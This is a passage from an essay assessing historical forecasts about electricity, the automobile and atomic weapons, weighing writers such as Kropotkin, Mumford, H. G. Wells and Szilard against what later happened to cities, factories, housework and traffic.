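The Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin made an early version of the argument in essays from 1888 to 1890, which became the book *Fields, Factories and Workshops*. He wanted people to combine farming with industry, and manual work with brain work. In a preface to a later edition, Kropotkin (1912) checked his forecasts against new evidence and declared them confirmed. Some villages were using water power to generate electricity for small workshops. In some cities, the machinery that powered electric lights at night ran small firms' motors by day. He also cited British factory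 inspectors' reports and a 1907 German census to show that small firms were holding their ground.

Few forecasters check their work so carefully, but the figures on the survival of small firms do not show that industry was moving to the countryside, since a small workshop can thrive in the middle of Berlin. Kropotkin's forecast that manufacturing would spread to many more nations has held up much better. He expected newcomers to develop their own industries so that more advanced countries could no longer exploit them, a motive that did not depend on electricity.

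The idea was most popular in the 1920s, as the historian Thomas Hughes recounts in Invention & Technology's *The Industrial Revolution That Never Came*. Gifford Pinchot, the governor of Pennsylvania, presented his version to the state legislature with the report of the Giant Power Survey Board (1925). He wanted huge power stations at the mines in western Pennsylvania, high-voltage lines to the industrial east, and branch lines to farms and small towns. An 1894 newspaper forecast, reproduced in Tesla Universe's *Newspaper and magazine articles related to Nikola Tesla*, had already described sending coal's energy by wire from the coalfields instead of moving the coal.

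Pinchot foresaw the structure of the electricity industry much better than electricity's effect on cities. He blamed steam for crowded cities, decaying villages and weaker family ties, and he expected electricity to reverse the concentration of industry. He was right that electric service would enter daily life "from the cradle to the grave". He also warned that, without strict regulation or public ownership, private companies would merge across state borders into a monopoly that no single state could control, which he called an "evil spider". The legislature never carried out his plan. By 1932 a handful of holding companies controlled most of the private electricity business, and Congress passed a law in 1935 to break them up.

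Henry Ford tried the idea. By 1924 he had opened small water-powered factories in villages near Detroit, some in old flour mills. According to Hughes, 17 men made screws and carburettor parts at Nankin, 25 mechanics worked on taps and dies at Plymouth, 150 women made generator cutouts at Phoenix and 350 men made valves at Northville. Ford let workers off at planting and harvest, and said that five hundred or a thousand people ought to be enough for any factory.

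Those four sites employed 542 people, while Ford's River Rouge complex employed about 100,000 by the end of the decade. The villages also depended on the giant plants to assemble their parts. Ford claimed that his costs were lower in the villages, but Hughes thinks the villages would probably have shown a loss if Ford had counted unused property and unfinished projects. Ford also liked that small groups of workers were less prone to labour agitation. His experiment was not a good test of the theory about wires, because he thought streams carried power better and so tied each factory to a dam.

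The critic Lewis Mumford gave the fullest account in *Technics and Civilization* (1934). Because electricity let each machine have its own motor, he expected small automated plants to replace the big-city assembly line, with trained technicians supervising them in pleasant surroundings. He thought some manufacturing might even take place in farmhouses. He also forecast that industrial dominance would pass from the coal-rich countries of Western Europe and North America to parts of Asia, Africa and South America with abundant water power. Much of the world's industry later moved to Asia, but not to Africa or South America, and China built its industry mainly on coal rather than water power.

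### Why the cities stayed

Electricity strengthened the centres of cities. Electric lifts and indoor lighting made tall buildings practical, and underground railways brought in the people who filled them. Hughes calls these dank railways a mockery of the sunlight and fresh air that forecasters had promised.

The same railways let people live further from their work. Manhattan's resident population fell from 2.3 million in 1910 to 1.9 million in 1930, even as its office towers rose, because families moved to outer districts that the new lines had opened. John Carty, the telephone engineer, had foreseen something like this in the 1893 survey, where he thought that electric trolleys might relieve overcrowding in cities and bring recreation within reach of rural people. Those who predicted decentralisation had reasoned about electric power for factories, but electric transport probably changed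 cities more in those decades.

Hughes offers two explanations for the failure. The forecasters leaned towards technological determinism, the view that a technology's properties largely determine its social effects. They also underestimated the people who already owned factories and city property, who adapted electricity to their own ends. Private utilities, for example, sent power from remote areas to growing cities and gave farms low priority because serving them earned little.

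Existing interests clearly mattered, but ordinary costs can explain much of the same behaviour. A mile of line past three farms brings in less money than a mile past three hundred flats, whoever owns the line. Electricity also removed only one of manufacturers' reasons for being in a city. A manufacturer who moved to a village would get cheap land but would leave behind suppliers, repair shops, railway sidings and a large pool of workers.

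From 1935 the federal government subsidised rural power lines through a new agency first headed by Morris Cooke, the engineer who had directed Pinchot's survey. Nearly all American farms had electricity by the mid-1950s, but the farm population fell from about 30 million in 1940 to under 16 million in 1960, as tractors replaced farm workers and towns offered better wages. This suggests that neglect by the utilities had not been the main obstacle to a rural revival.

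Pinchot and Mumford might answer that their forecasts were conditional. Pinchot wanted public control of the grid, and Mumford expected scientists and engineers to take over from financiers and soldiers. Neither condition was met in the United States. In the Soviet Union, however, the state owned all the power stations and large factories. Lenin had set up a commission to electrify the country in 1920, and the state used its plants to build enormous industrial cities. The urban share of the population rose from 18 per cent in the 1926 census to 33 per cent in the 1939 census. Public ownership was therefore not enough to produce the result Pinchot expected.

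### The factories that did leave

After the Second World War, many factories did move out of American cities. Thomas Sugrue's *The Origins of the Urban Crisis* (1996) records that the three big car makers built 25 new plants in the Detroit area between 1947 and 1958, all in the suburbs. Detroit itself lost 134,000 manufacturing jobs between 1947 and 1963.

Electric motors helped factories move out of the city. Steam-age builders put factories on several floors to shorten the shafts that carried power from the engine to the machines. With a motor on each machine, a manufacturer could spread the work across one huge floor and move materials by crane and conveyor instead of hauling them upstairs. A single-storey plant needs a lot of land, which is cheap only outside the city. Lorries could reach such a site without a railway, and workers could drive there from suburbs that the car had made possible.

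Hughes's account ends before this development, which partly supports the people he criticises. They were right that electricity would make factories less tied to city centres, and partly right about why. But the move came a generation later than they expected. The new plants employed thousands of people on assembly lines, not the few dozen craftsmen they had imagined going home to their fields, and many of the workers left behind in Detroit had good reason to regret the change.

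Oswald did better with a narrower forecast in 1893, when he wrote that "Cotton will be spun where it grows". The first large mill to run entirely on electric motors opened in South Carolina a year later. By the mid-1920s southern mills had more active spindles than New England's, though cheap labour was probably the South's main attraction. Oswald was less accurate in suggesting that Birmingham, Alabama, might become the great city of the future.

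### The forty-year wait for productivity

Few forecasters predicted how long factories would take to gain much from electricity. In a steam-driven factory, one engine turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shafts down to the machines. The whole system had to turn even if only one lathe was working, and a broken shaft could stop an entire floor. Machines that needed the most power stood nearest the engine, regardless of the order in which the work was done.

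Warren Devine traced how factories adopted electric motors in a 1983 article, *From Shafts to Wires*. Manufacturers began by replacing the steam engine with one large electric motor and keeping all the shafts and belts. Next they gave each group of machines a smaller motor and a short shaft. Finally they put a motor on every machine and took the shafts down. Replacing the engine alone saved some fuel, but power was a small part of most manufacturers' costs. The large gains came when manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work, use the space overhead for cranes, let in more light and shut down one machine without stopping the rest.

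Ausubel and Marchetti, using Devine's figures, estimate that electric drive, which appeared around 1890, took fifty years to replace the old system. The economist Paul David linked this delay to productivity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and only a little over half by about 1920. Manufacturing productivity, or output for a given amount of labour and capital, grew by well under 1 per cent a year in the 1910s and by about 5 per cent a year in the 1920s, forty years after Edison's first station opened in New York.

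David compared industries that had adopted electric motors at different rates and attributed about half of the acceleration to the growth in motors. That share is uncertain because the industries that bought the most motors may also have had better managers or faster-growing markets. But the timing is hard to explain if electricity raised productivity as soon as a factory was connected.

Researchers disagree about the cause of the delay. Ausubel and Marchetti call the resistance "more mental than economic or technical". David thought it made economic sense to wait. The full benefit of electric drive required a new building, so the owner of a four-storey mill would have had to scrap a building, shafts and belts that still worked. If the resistance had been mainly mental, owners of new factories should have been almost as slow to adopt electric drive as owners of old ones. David found that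 it spread early in expanding industries, such as tobacco and electrical machinery, where firms were building new plants anyway. This favours his explanation, although architects and engineers also needed time to learn how to design the new factories.

A May 1893 article in The Iron Age, a trade journal, suggests that the benefits were hard to foresee because people had to use electric power before they could see what to do with it. The article described machine tools with motors built directly into them. The idea was obvious to anyone who had seen the makeshift arrangements in a shop that already used electric power, but most people had not considered it until such shops became common.

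Electric motors also had a use that Mumford would not have welcomed. They had already helped to create the moving assembly line, the most famous form of the big-factory labour that he expected individual motors to end. Ford's managers began the experiments that led to the line in April 1913. Nye, in After the American Century, explains that the line depended on electric power because motors, furnaces and lights could be placed wherever the sequence of work required, which shafts and belts did not allow.

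### Housework

Writers had been promising relief from household labour since the 1880s. Macnie imagined so many machines that servants were no longer needed and men and women worked three hours a day. In Bellamy's novel, municipal services replaced home cooking and cleaning. In 1892 the British engineer James Gordon wrote that most manual labour would become unnecessary. Wilcox was less ambitious and expected servants, trained at government colleges, to be more plentiful than ever.

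Most households that employed servants in 1893 would have had none by the 1950s, so Macnie was right about servants and Wilcox was wrong. But the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan, in *More Work for Mother* (1983), found that appliances had made housework much less exhausting without giving housewives the free time forecasters had promised. The sociologist Joann Vanek had earlier compared American time-use surveys and found that women without paid jobs did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and about 55 in the 1960s.

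Cowan explained this by looking at who had done each task before. Families who had sent their washing out, or paid a laundress to come in, bought a washing machine, and the housewife did the laundry herself. Gas and electric stoves spared men and boys from chopping wood and carrying coal, but someone still had to cook. Standards also rose, and people changed their shirts more often once washing them took less effort. A forecaster who timed the old wash-day and the new machine would have correctly estimated the labour saved on each load but missed the extra loads and the disappearance of the laundress.

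The finding is strongest for full-time housewives, a group that shrank over time. Vanek found that women with paid jobs did about half as much housework. In a 2009 study that covered women with and without paid jobs, the economist Valerie Ramey estimated that women's average housework fell by about six hours a week between 1900 and 1965 and by another twelve by 2005. Men's rose by about thirteen hours a week over the whole period.

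## The automobile

A car's main use is to carry people or goods by road, so its forecasters did not have to guess among dozens of uses, as the forecasters of electricity had. Even so, none of the 74 contributors to the 1893 survey foresaw the car, as the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) points out in a history of transport predictions, but by 1900 American newspapers and magazines were full of forecasts about a horseless age.

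### A car for every clerk

In *The Car Culture* (1975), the historian James Flink collected many of these forecasts and found that Americans expected a cheap, reliable car for ordinary people well before anyone could make one. *The Horseless Carriage*, an item the Ann Arbor Democrat reprinted from a magazine in the 1890s, described how a New Yorker on $2,000 a year might drive twenty miles from his flat in an hour. The writer thought the main result would be more tennis, baseball and golf.

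Late in 1900 Albert Pope, the leading American maker of bicycles and cars, predicted that within ten years the country's large cities would have more cars than they had horses at the time. He was too optimistic about the date, but his forecast was quite good for a salesman's. The United States had nearly three million non-farm horses in 1900 and, according to Flink, only 458,500 registered motor vehicles in 1910. But *Putting the Car Before the Horse* (2024), a review of the car's social history in America, puts registrations at about 8,000 in 1900 and 3.4 million in 1916.

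Forecasters who expected mass car ownership usually reasoned that prices would fall. They were right that ownership would grow and that lower prices would cause it, although prices rose at first. The average car from one large group of manufacturers cost $1,170 in 1903 and $1,784 in 1905, because the makers could sell every expensive car they built. The price of Henry Ford's Model T then fell from $850 in 1908 to under $300 by the mid-1920s, and by 1929 there was about one car for every five Americans.

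The same forecast would have been much too early for Britain. Flink attributes the difference mainly to American incomes, which were higher and more evenly spread. Morris, the most important British manufacturer, didn't install a moving assembly line until 1934, two decades after Ford, because too few people in Britain could afford cars for the investment to be worthwhile. Anyone could have compared wages in the two countries in 1900, so this difference was foreseeable too.

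Many forecasters expected cars to be electric. A newspaper feature, *The Marvelous Vogue of the Automobile* (1899), predicted that every man would own one and charge it from coin-operated plugs in the street. Expecting electric cars was sensible, since American makers built more of them than petrol cars in 1900. Petrol cars replaced them because they went further and could refuel almost anywhere. The silence and clean air that people had looked forward to depended partly on cars being electric.

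### Life without the horse

Forecasters expected cars to make cities cleaner by replacing horses. Flink reports that horses dropped about 2.5 million pounds of manure and 60,000 gallons of urine on New York's streets every day, and that the city removed some 15,000 dead horses a year. The manure blew about as dust in dry weather, and people tracked it into their homes in wet weather. Health officials blamed it for the flies that spread disease among city children.

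The car did rid city streets of horse manure, as predicted, and few other forecasts about the car were so completely right. The health benefit is less certain. *Putting the Car Before the Horse* says that the risk of disease from manure-bred flies was fairly low. Deaths from diarrhoea among city children fell steeply, but cities were cleaning up their water and milk in the same decades.

People also expected the car to make cities quieter. Iron wheels on cobblestones made a terrible noise, and horses needed the cobbles for a foothold. Without horses, cities could lay smooth asphalt for rubber tyres. In 1899 *Scientific American* predicted that this would remove much of the nervous strain of city life, and *The Marvelous Vogue* predicted that nobody would need to go to the country for a rest. One motor car on asphalt probably is quieter than a wagon on cobbles, but these forecasts didn't allow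 for how many cars there would be, how fast they would go or how often their drivers would sound the horn.

Americans moved to the suburbs in large numbers, as forecasters had expected. One enthusiast quoted by Flink pictured factory workers driving home to little farms or seaside houses twenty or thirty miles away, where they would be healthier, happier and more intelligent. By 2000 about half of all Americans lived in suburbs, but few of them had farms, and nobody has shown that living there made them more intelligent. None of the forecasts in Flink's account anticipated that lenders and builders would keep most black families out of the new suburbs for decades.

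A forecast about rural life also got the car's direct effect right and its indirect effect wrong. In 1902 a writer in *Outing Magazine* expected the car to bring farm families closer to towns and neighbours, and so end the loneliness that drove many of them to the cities. The car did make farms much less isolated, but people kept leaving because loneliness had been only one of their reasons. Farmers who could drive to a larger town also had less use for the village shop.

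### The harms that people saw, and those they missed

Flink concludes that nobody foresaw the long-term harm and expense of mass car ownership. He mentions exhaust, which became a more dangerous pollutant than horse manure, and the total spending on cars, fuel, repairs, roads, insurance and accidents. He is mostly right, though some people came closer to foreseeing these effects than his conclusion suggests.

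Pedro Salom, who built electric cars in Philadelphia, complained in the 1890s that petrol motors gave off a stinking smoke of partly burned fuel. He asked his audience to imagine "thousands of such vehicles on the streets", a step most forecasters left out. Salom had a rival product to sell, but *Putting the Car Before the Horse* notes that petrol-car makers also worried that governments would regulate exhaust smoke as a nuisance. It adds that the trade magazine *Horseless Age* discussed whether fuel would run short.

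People knew about the smell and the smoke, but the more serious harms would have been much harder to foresee. Chemists did not work out how sunlight turns exhaust gases into smog until around 1950, and lead poisoning from petrol came from an additive discovered only in 1921. Popper's argument would lead us to expect this difficulty, since the damage depended on knowledge and inventions that did not yet exist. Later inventions also undid some of the harm. FHWA reports that emissions from American road vehicles fell by 77 per cent after 1970, even though people drove much more, and attributes most of the fall to the catalytic converter.

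Anyone could, however, have compared the cost of a car with that of public transport. In *Rapid Transit in Cities* (1892), the engineer Thomas Curtis Clarke calculated that the average New Yorker took 248 rides a year on trams and elevated trains. At five cents each, those rides cost $12.40. The popular Oldsmobile of 1901 cost $650, not including petrol or replacement tyres, which would have paid for 52 years of rides for one person, or about ten years for a family of five.

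Forecasters overlooked this because they compared the car with the horse mile for mile. Tests suggested that a car did about three times as much work for the same running costs, and doctors, who drove all day, did save money. But most families had never kept a horse, and those that had did not travel far enough to save money by switching to a car. It is much the same error as timing one load of washing and forgetting that people would wash more often.

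Cars began killing people in the street almost at once, so these deaths hardly needed foreseeing. According to a University of Geneva account, crowds in Germany attacked motorists so often that a 1909 law let a driver who had run someone over leave the scene and report to the police the next day. *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, in the MIT Press Reader, quotes New York's highest court, which said in 1913 that the size and weight of cars could make them "a most serious danger". The court therefore put most of the responsibility for safety on drivers.

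Few people seem to have guessed how many deaths cars would cause. Many had expected cars to be safer than horses, which bolt, and believed that a car at twenty miles an hour could stop in less space than a carriage at a trot. Cars killed more than 30,000 Americans in 1930, and road crashes now kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide. Even opponents of speeding were not necessarily against cars. A lawyer for the Long Island Protective Society, one of the fiercest groups, said in 1902 that the car was "with us to stay" and that many members owned one.

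Some people worried that the car would increase class resentment. Woodrow Wilson, then president of Princeton University, complained in 1906 that nothing had done more to spread socialist feeling, because the car displayed the arrogance of the rich. This worry was reasonable while only the rich could afford cars, but it did not last. A major car dealer had already noticed bank clerks among his customers in 1903, and by 1907 bankers were worrying instead that too many people were mortgaging their homes to buy cars.

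### Wells and the one-hour journey

Most of these forecasts concern a single benefit or harm. In *Anticipations*, Wells (1902) tried to work out how one change would lead to the next, and the book is the best early example of structural prediction applied to the car. It first appeared in 1901, shortly before the lecture in which he compared foresight to geology.

He assumed that engineers would soon produce a light engine that was quiet, smooth and odourless. Given that, he expected three sorts of vehicle: lorries, motor buses, and private or hired cars that could travel 300 miles in a day. Bus companies would compete with suburban railways, but slow horse traffic would hold their buses back on ordinary roads, so they would fight for the right to build their own roads. Lorry and car-hire firms would join in, and the separate stretches would gradually link up into long trunk routes.

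The roads Wells imagined resemble modern motorways. He thought they could have a smooth surface, probably of asphalt, because no horseshoes or iron wheels would touch them. They would be wide, with opposing traffic kept apart, and where two roads met, one stream of traffic would cross the other by a bridge.

Wells got the date badly wrong. He imagined an Englishman in 1910 reading with surprise that America and Germany already had thousands of miles of these roads. Germany reached about two thousand miles around 1940, and Britain opened its first motorway in 1958. He was also wrong about who would build and use them. Governments usually built them, mostly for private cars and lorries rather than buses. But he was right about the main reason for building them, which was that fast traffic is not much use if it has to wait behind slow traffic.

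He thought railways would survive for at least a century by carrying coal, timber and other heavy goods, along with cheap excursions. A company that has already paid for its track, he reasoned, will keep running trains as long as they cover their day-to-day costs. Heavy freight is still one of the railways' main businesses, but he underestimated how many commuters they would carry.

In his second chapter, on cities, Wells argued that a city's size depends on how far its people can travel in an hour. People who work in a city have to travel there and back each day, and he thought they would not put up with much more than an hour each way.

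| Way of travelling | Distance covered in an hour | Land within reach |
|---|---|---|
| On foot | 4 miles | about 50 square miles |
| By horse | 7 to 8 miles | about 150 to 200 square miles |
| Cheap suburban transport at 30 miles an hour | 30 miles | about 2,800 square miles |
| Fast transport for the better-off | 100 miles | about 31,000 square miles |

Doubling travel speed quadruples the land people can choose from without travelling for longer, because the area of a circle grows with the square of its radius. A 4-mile radius takes in 50 square miles, and an 8-mile radius 201. Extending the radius from 4 miles to 30 multiplies the land by 56.

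Wells weighed people's reasons for moving out against their reasons for staying near the centre, whereas many forecasters of electric power had mistakenly assumed that factories would spread out just because they could. People wanted gardens, fresh air for their children and a house of their own, but shops, schools, doctors and the pleasure of crowds kept them near the centre. He thought that telephones and a better parcel post would make it less important to live near shops, and that schools and doctors would follow families out to smaller towns. Only the love of crowds would remain as strong, so the old centre would survive as a place for shopping, theatres and meeting people. He even expected some businessmen to work from home by telephone.

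Wells admitted that he had previously expected London's population to multiply by seven over the next hundred years because it had done so over the previous hundred, and that he had thought everyone would have to live in gigantic tenements. He came to the opposite conclusion once he asked what had made cities grow.

### Southern England in 2000

Wells forecast that a Londoner in 2000 might be able to choose a home almost anywhere in England and Wales south of Nottingham and east of Exeter. Most of Great Britain would become a single "urban region", with houses scattered among woods, parks, golf links and poultry farms. He expected London, in this spread-out form, to have well over twenty million people.

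Wells was right that people would move outward from London. Greater London's population fell from about 8.6 million in 1939 to 6.8 million in 1981, while the counties around it grew. By 2001 London and the two official regions next to it held a little over twenty million people. Someone in Peterborough, 75 miles to the north, could reach central London by train in under an hour. For most people, though, Wells's limit of an hour each way was too high. Cesare Marchetti argued in 1994 that people in very different societies spend about an hour a day travelling in total, half of what Wells allowed. His argument does support Wells's broader idea that people use extra speed to go further rather than to save time.

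Wells also overestimated how far people would commute. The train from Exeter to London still took more than two hours in 2000, and few people made the journey every day. The towns of southern England did not merge either. From 1947, British planning law required permission for almost any new building, and the authorities kept a green belt of about 2,000 square miles around London largely free of houses. Only about a tenth of England's land was urban by 2001. Wells had also expected people to choose their own sites and build individual homes, and uniform housing estates to disappear. But land with building permission was scarce and expensive, so most people bought what developers had built.

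The travel-time argument explained well how travel speeds affected where people could live, but it did not account for legal limits. The same speeds led to far more scattered settlement in the United States, where planners had less power to prevent it.

The forecasts for other cities were worse. Wells expected Berlin and St Petersburg to pass twenty million. He thought New York, Philadelphia and Chicago would probably reach forty million, and that Hankow, now part of Wuhan, almost certainly would. Berlin had 3.4 million people in 2000 and Wuhan about eight million. Whether he was right about New York depends on the boundary used. Its metropolitan area, as usually defined, had about 19 million people, but the chain of cities from Boston to Washington, which Wells foresaw in part, had about 50 million.

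### Giving Wells a mark

Paul Crabtree, a retired US government analyst, assessed the dozens of predictions in *Anticipations* for *The Futurist* magazine in 2007. He judged about 80 per cent at least partly right and 60 per cent "extremely accurate", according to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction*.

Wells also made substantial errors. He put flying in a footnote because he thought it would never seriously change transport, since man is a land animal who gets sick and giddy. Airlines carried more than 1.6 billion passengers in 2000. In a later chapter he predicted that someone would very probably fly an aeroplane successfully before 1950, and the Wright brothers did so two years after the book came out. He could not imagine a submarine doing anything except suffocate its crew. The Wilson Quarterly adds that he expected a kind of Unitarian Protestantism to dominate religion,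 and that it apparently never occurred to him that women might take jobs in nearly the same numbers as men.

Wells also designed a replacement for London's underground trains. Passengers would step across seven parallel moving platforms, each going four miles an hour faster than the last, up to 28 miles an hour. He thought something like this might exist in thirty or forty years. Moving walkways today mostly carry people through airports at about walking pace.

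Crabtree's score is useful, but I would not put much weight on the exact numbers, here or in any percentage of this kind.

One person, who knew what had happened, graded all the forecasts and admired the book enough to call them remarkable. A stricter reader might count fewer of them as "partly right". Wells was also a natural choice because people already remembered him as a prophet, which is a form of selection by hindsight.

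Wells's total also depends on how the grader divides up the text. If the motor road counts as one success against four failures (flying, submarines, moving platforms and working women), he scores one out of five. If the road, its asphalt, its width, its separated traffic and its bridges count as five successes, he scores five out of nine for the same predictions. Grading his argument is more informative than counting the details, and his argument about travel time was good.

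### Watkins and the experts of 1900

In Ladies' Home Journal (1900), the journalist John Elfreth Watkins published a list of forecasts for the next hundred years. He said he had collected them from leading scientists and scholars, each speaking about his own field. Several were about cars, which would become cheaper than horses were in 1900 and replace every horse-drawn vehicle, making a horse in harness as rare as a yoked ox. Americans would live in suburbs, and the city house would practically disappear.

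The forecasts about adoption were fairly accurate. The Saturday Evening Post's *The Predictor Who Got It Right (Mostly)* rates the price forecast as barely true, because it estimates that a work horse in 1900 cost about $6,400 in modern money, roughly the price of the cheapest new car when the article appeared. The forecasts about cities were much less accurate. Watkins expected all fast traffic in large cities to run through tunnels or along high trestles, leaving the cities free of noise.

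Two graders can easily disagree about a list like this. A column in Scientific American rates Watkins's forecast that large cities would have no streetcars as mostly true, and most American cities did scrap theirs. But he was wrong about the reason. He expected traffic to leave the surface altogether, whereas buses and cars replaced the streetcars on the same streets.

Watkins and Wells both foresaw the suburbs, but they disagreed about what people would do with faster transport. Watkins thought the trip from home to office would take "a few minutes only", while Wells thought people would go on travelling for up to an hour and live further out. In 2000 the average American took about 25 minutes to get to work, so Wells was closer. According to the Saturday Evening Post, every one of Watkins's forecasts described an improvement. It is hard to foresee problems from speed if you assume it only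 saves time.

### Why the streets filled up again

The forecast that cars would relieve congestion was carefully argued. An 1896 *Scientific American* article quoted by Flink blamed congestion on the tramlines. Trams ran on fixed tracks and had right of way, so they obstructed other vehicles and got stuck themselves. If a city removed the rails, laid asphalt from kerb to kerb and replaced the trams with motor vehicles that could pass one another, the same traffic would move with fewer interruptions. Cars were also shorter than a horse and carriage. A writer in *Harper's Weekly* calculated that removing the horses would make room for at least 50% more vehicles.

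Commercial Motor's *The Traffic of London* (1918) made a similar case for buses. A motor bus carried three passengers for every two in a horse bus, and because it was faster, three motor buses could use the road in place of two horse buses. London could therefore move nine people with the congestion that four used to cause, which was equivalent to more than doubling the width of its roads.

The arithmetic is correct if people make the same journeys as before. But when driving becomes faster or cheaper, it attracts people who used to walk, take the tram or stay at home. Each of them gains by driving and is not charged for the delay to everyone else.

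Suppose a tram on its own track crosses a town in 30 minutes. A car would take 10 minutes on an empty street, but each car adds a hundredth of a minute to every other car's trip. With 1,000 cars, the drive takes 20 minutes. One more driver saves ten minutes compared with the tram, but adds about ten minutes in total to the other drivers' trips. Driving is still faster than the tram, so people keep switching until there are 2,000 cars. The drive then takes 30 minutes, and nobody is better off than on the tram.

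If the town doubles the width of the street, each car causes only half as much delay, and the drive falls to 20 minutes. More people then switch to driving, and at 4,000 cars the drive takes 30 minutes again, so the wider road no longer saves any time. The new journeys are still worth something, because real drivers differ and many would prefer a slow car to a crowded tram.

Wells could have foreseen the congestion from his own travel-time argument, which implies that faster travel makes it worse. If people are willing to travel for an hour, doubling the speed lets them live twice as far away. If the same number of commuters spread evenly over the larger circle, their average journey doubles, and so does the total distance they travel. If the town fills the new land as densely as the old, four times as many people head for the same centre each morning. The 1918 calculation gave London's buses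 a gain of 2.25 times, which would not be nearly enough for that many people. Private cars would use up the space much sooner because they carry far fewer people than buses for the room they take.

Wells came close to foreseeing that better roads would attract more vehicles. He warned that every new main road in a city would create "new whirlpools of traffic" at its junctions, and he doubted that wider streets were the answer. But he was thinking only about how the streams of vehicles would cross.

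Clarke had already described the missing step in 1892, before the car was a practical vehicle. He wrote that better transport facilities led to more travel, and so to demand for still more facilities, without any end that he could see. Horse trams more than doubled the area of a city, he explained, and electric and cable cars quadrupled it without making anyone travel for longer. This brought relief for a time, but then people moved out to the new districts, the population grew, everyone rode more often, and the lines filled up. New York's population rose by about two-thirds between 1865 and 1890, while the number of fares rose almost fivefold. Clarke saw the same thing in Berlin, London, Boston and Chicago.

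In 1905, Commercial Motor reported a Royal Commission's finding that Londoners' move to homes further out necessarily increased daily travel. Only about 25,000 people still slept in the City of London, down from 112,063 in 1861, but more than a million entered and left it every day.

People forecasting the car's effects could have read all this, and their failure to use it is harder to excuse than their failure to predict smog. They may have thought it applied only to rail transport. A tram company has to pay for each new line, while a car seemed able to go anywhere, and Flink says people assumed that improving the streets would cost very little. Forecasters also compared one car with one horse, which makes the car look better in almost every way.

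The mistake persisted after cars replaced horses. A British official account from the 1920s, in The National Archives' *Trouble with traffic*, lists new methods of transport among the causes of congestion but treats narrow streets as the main one. By 1969, according to a *National Geographic* article that FHWA quotes, new American roads often clogged as soon as they opened. Cars that could do a hundred miles an hour averaged about ten in city streets, not much faster than the six to eight that horse-drawn traffic had averaged in business districts. The economists Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner found in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (2011) that driving in American cities increases roughly in proportion to the length of motorway lanes.

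Charging drivers for the delay they cause works better than widening the road, because it discourages the journeys people value least. In 2003, London began charging people to drive in the city centre. The London Assembly's transport committee credits the charge with holding down private traffic and making room for buses, cyclists and pedestrians. But more than a decade after the charge began, the committee reported that congestion was rising sharply again across the city.

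## Nuclear weapons as foreseen before Hiroshima

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, three weeks before it bombed Hiroshima. Most people who forecast the car's effects had seen a car, but anyone who wrote about atomic weapons before that test had to reason from physics and from what they knew of governments. A novelist did so in 1914, and a few physicists followed.

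### Wells's atomic war

In *The World Set Free* (1914), H. G. Wells imagined a war fought with what he called atomic bombs. Scientists already knew that radium gives off energy for centuries as its atoms break down, but nobody could speed this up. Wells supposed that someone would learn in 1933 to release the energy of heavy elements at will. Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie produced the first artificial radioactivity in January 1934. The dates were close by luck, since Wells had no grounds for choosing 1933 over another year.

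According to Standard Ebooks' summary of *The World Set Free*, cheap atomic engines cause massive unemployment in the novel. A world war breaks out in the 1950s, and airmen drop atomic bombs over the side of their aircraft by hand. Each bomb keeps exploding for days or weeks, like a small volcano, and is "absolutely unapproachable and uncontrollable" (quoted in Ptak, 2018).

Wells was right that a single aircraft could wreck the middle of a city and that the ground could stay dangerous afterwards. He was wrong about how long the explosion would last, since a real bomb releases nearly all its energy in about a millionth of a second. He also expected atomic engines to come before atomic bombs, but the first nuclear power station to supply a public grid opened in 1954, nine years after Hiroshima.

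The war in the novel destroys most of the world's great cities. According to the University of Illinois Library's *H. G. Wells. The World Set Free*, the nations then disband in favour of a world government because they dare not risk another war. Real governments reacted to the destruction of two cities by building more bombs. Wells's forecast required hundreds of ruined cities, so it remains untested. But his reasoning was much weaker here than in his work on travel time. He assumed that frightened leaders would do what was best for everyone, and he gave no individual leader a reason to disarm first.

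### Szilard and the secret

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932. In September 1933, while a refugee in London, he saw a newspaper report of a speech by Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day. Rutherford had said that anyone who hoped to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal" was "talking moonshine" (reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Nuclear Age Begins*).

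Rutherford was right about those means. Physicists were splitting atoms by firing particles at them, and most missed, so they put in far more energy than they got out. Szilard thought that if an atom released two neutrons after absorbing one, those could split two more atoms, and the number would keep doubling. He did not yet know which element would work, but in uranium, eighty doublings would split about half a kilogram.

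Leo Szilard applied for patents on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, and later assigned one to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He explained afterwards that he had known what a chain reaction would mean because he had read H. G. Wells. This is only his own recollection, but it fits his secrecy at a time when hardly any other physicist thought there was anything to hide.

After Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in Berlin that uranium atoms split, Szilard feared a German bomb, as the Nuclear Museum's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017) relates. He asked physicists in New York and Paris to stop publishing measurements of the neutrons that uranium releases. The New York group agreed reluctantly, but the Paris group published in the spring of 1939. American scientists began withholding papers in 1940. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading American scientists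 had stopped publishing on the subject, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

Szilard also helped write the letter about such bombs that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. Their example was a bomb "carried by boat and exploded in a port" (quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Turn Back the Clock*). They thought it might be too heavy for an aircraft to carry.

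### A bomb to answer a bomb

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out in March 1940 why a bomb could be much lighter than physicists had thought. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that splits most readily. A chain reaction could run through a small lump of separated uranium-235 before the lump blew apart. They calculated that about 600 grams would sustain the reaction. They were right about the principle, but a bare sphere actually needs about 50 kilograms, more than eighty times as much. The mistake made the bomb look much easier to build than it was, which probably helped to interest the British government.

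Frisch and Peierls also expected the bomb to be "practically irresistible", because no structure could withstand it (reprinted in The Generalist Academy's *The atom bomb memo*, 2022). They thought it might be "unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country" because it would kill so many civilians (quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*). But Germany might be building one, and no shelter would protect people on a large scale, so they concluded that "the most effective reply would be a counter-threat with a similar bomb" (*Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*). They argued that Britain should start work at once, even if it never meant to use the bomb.

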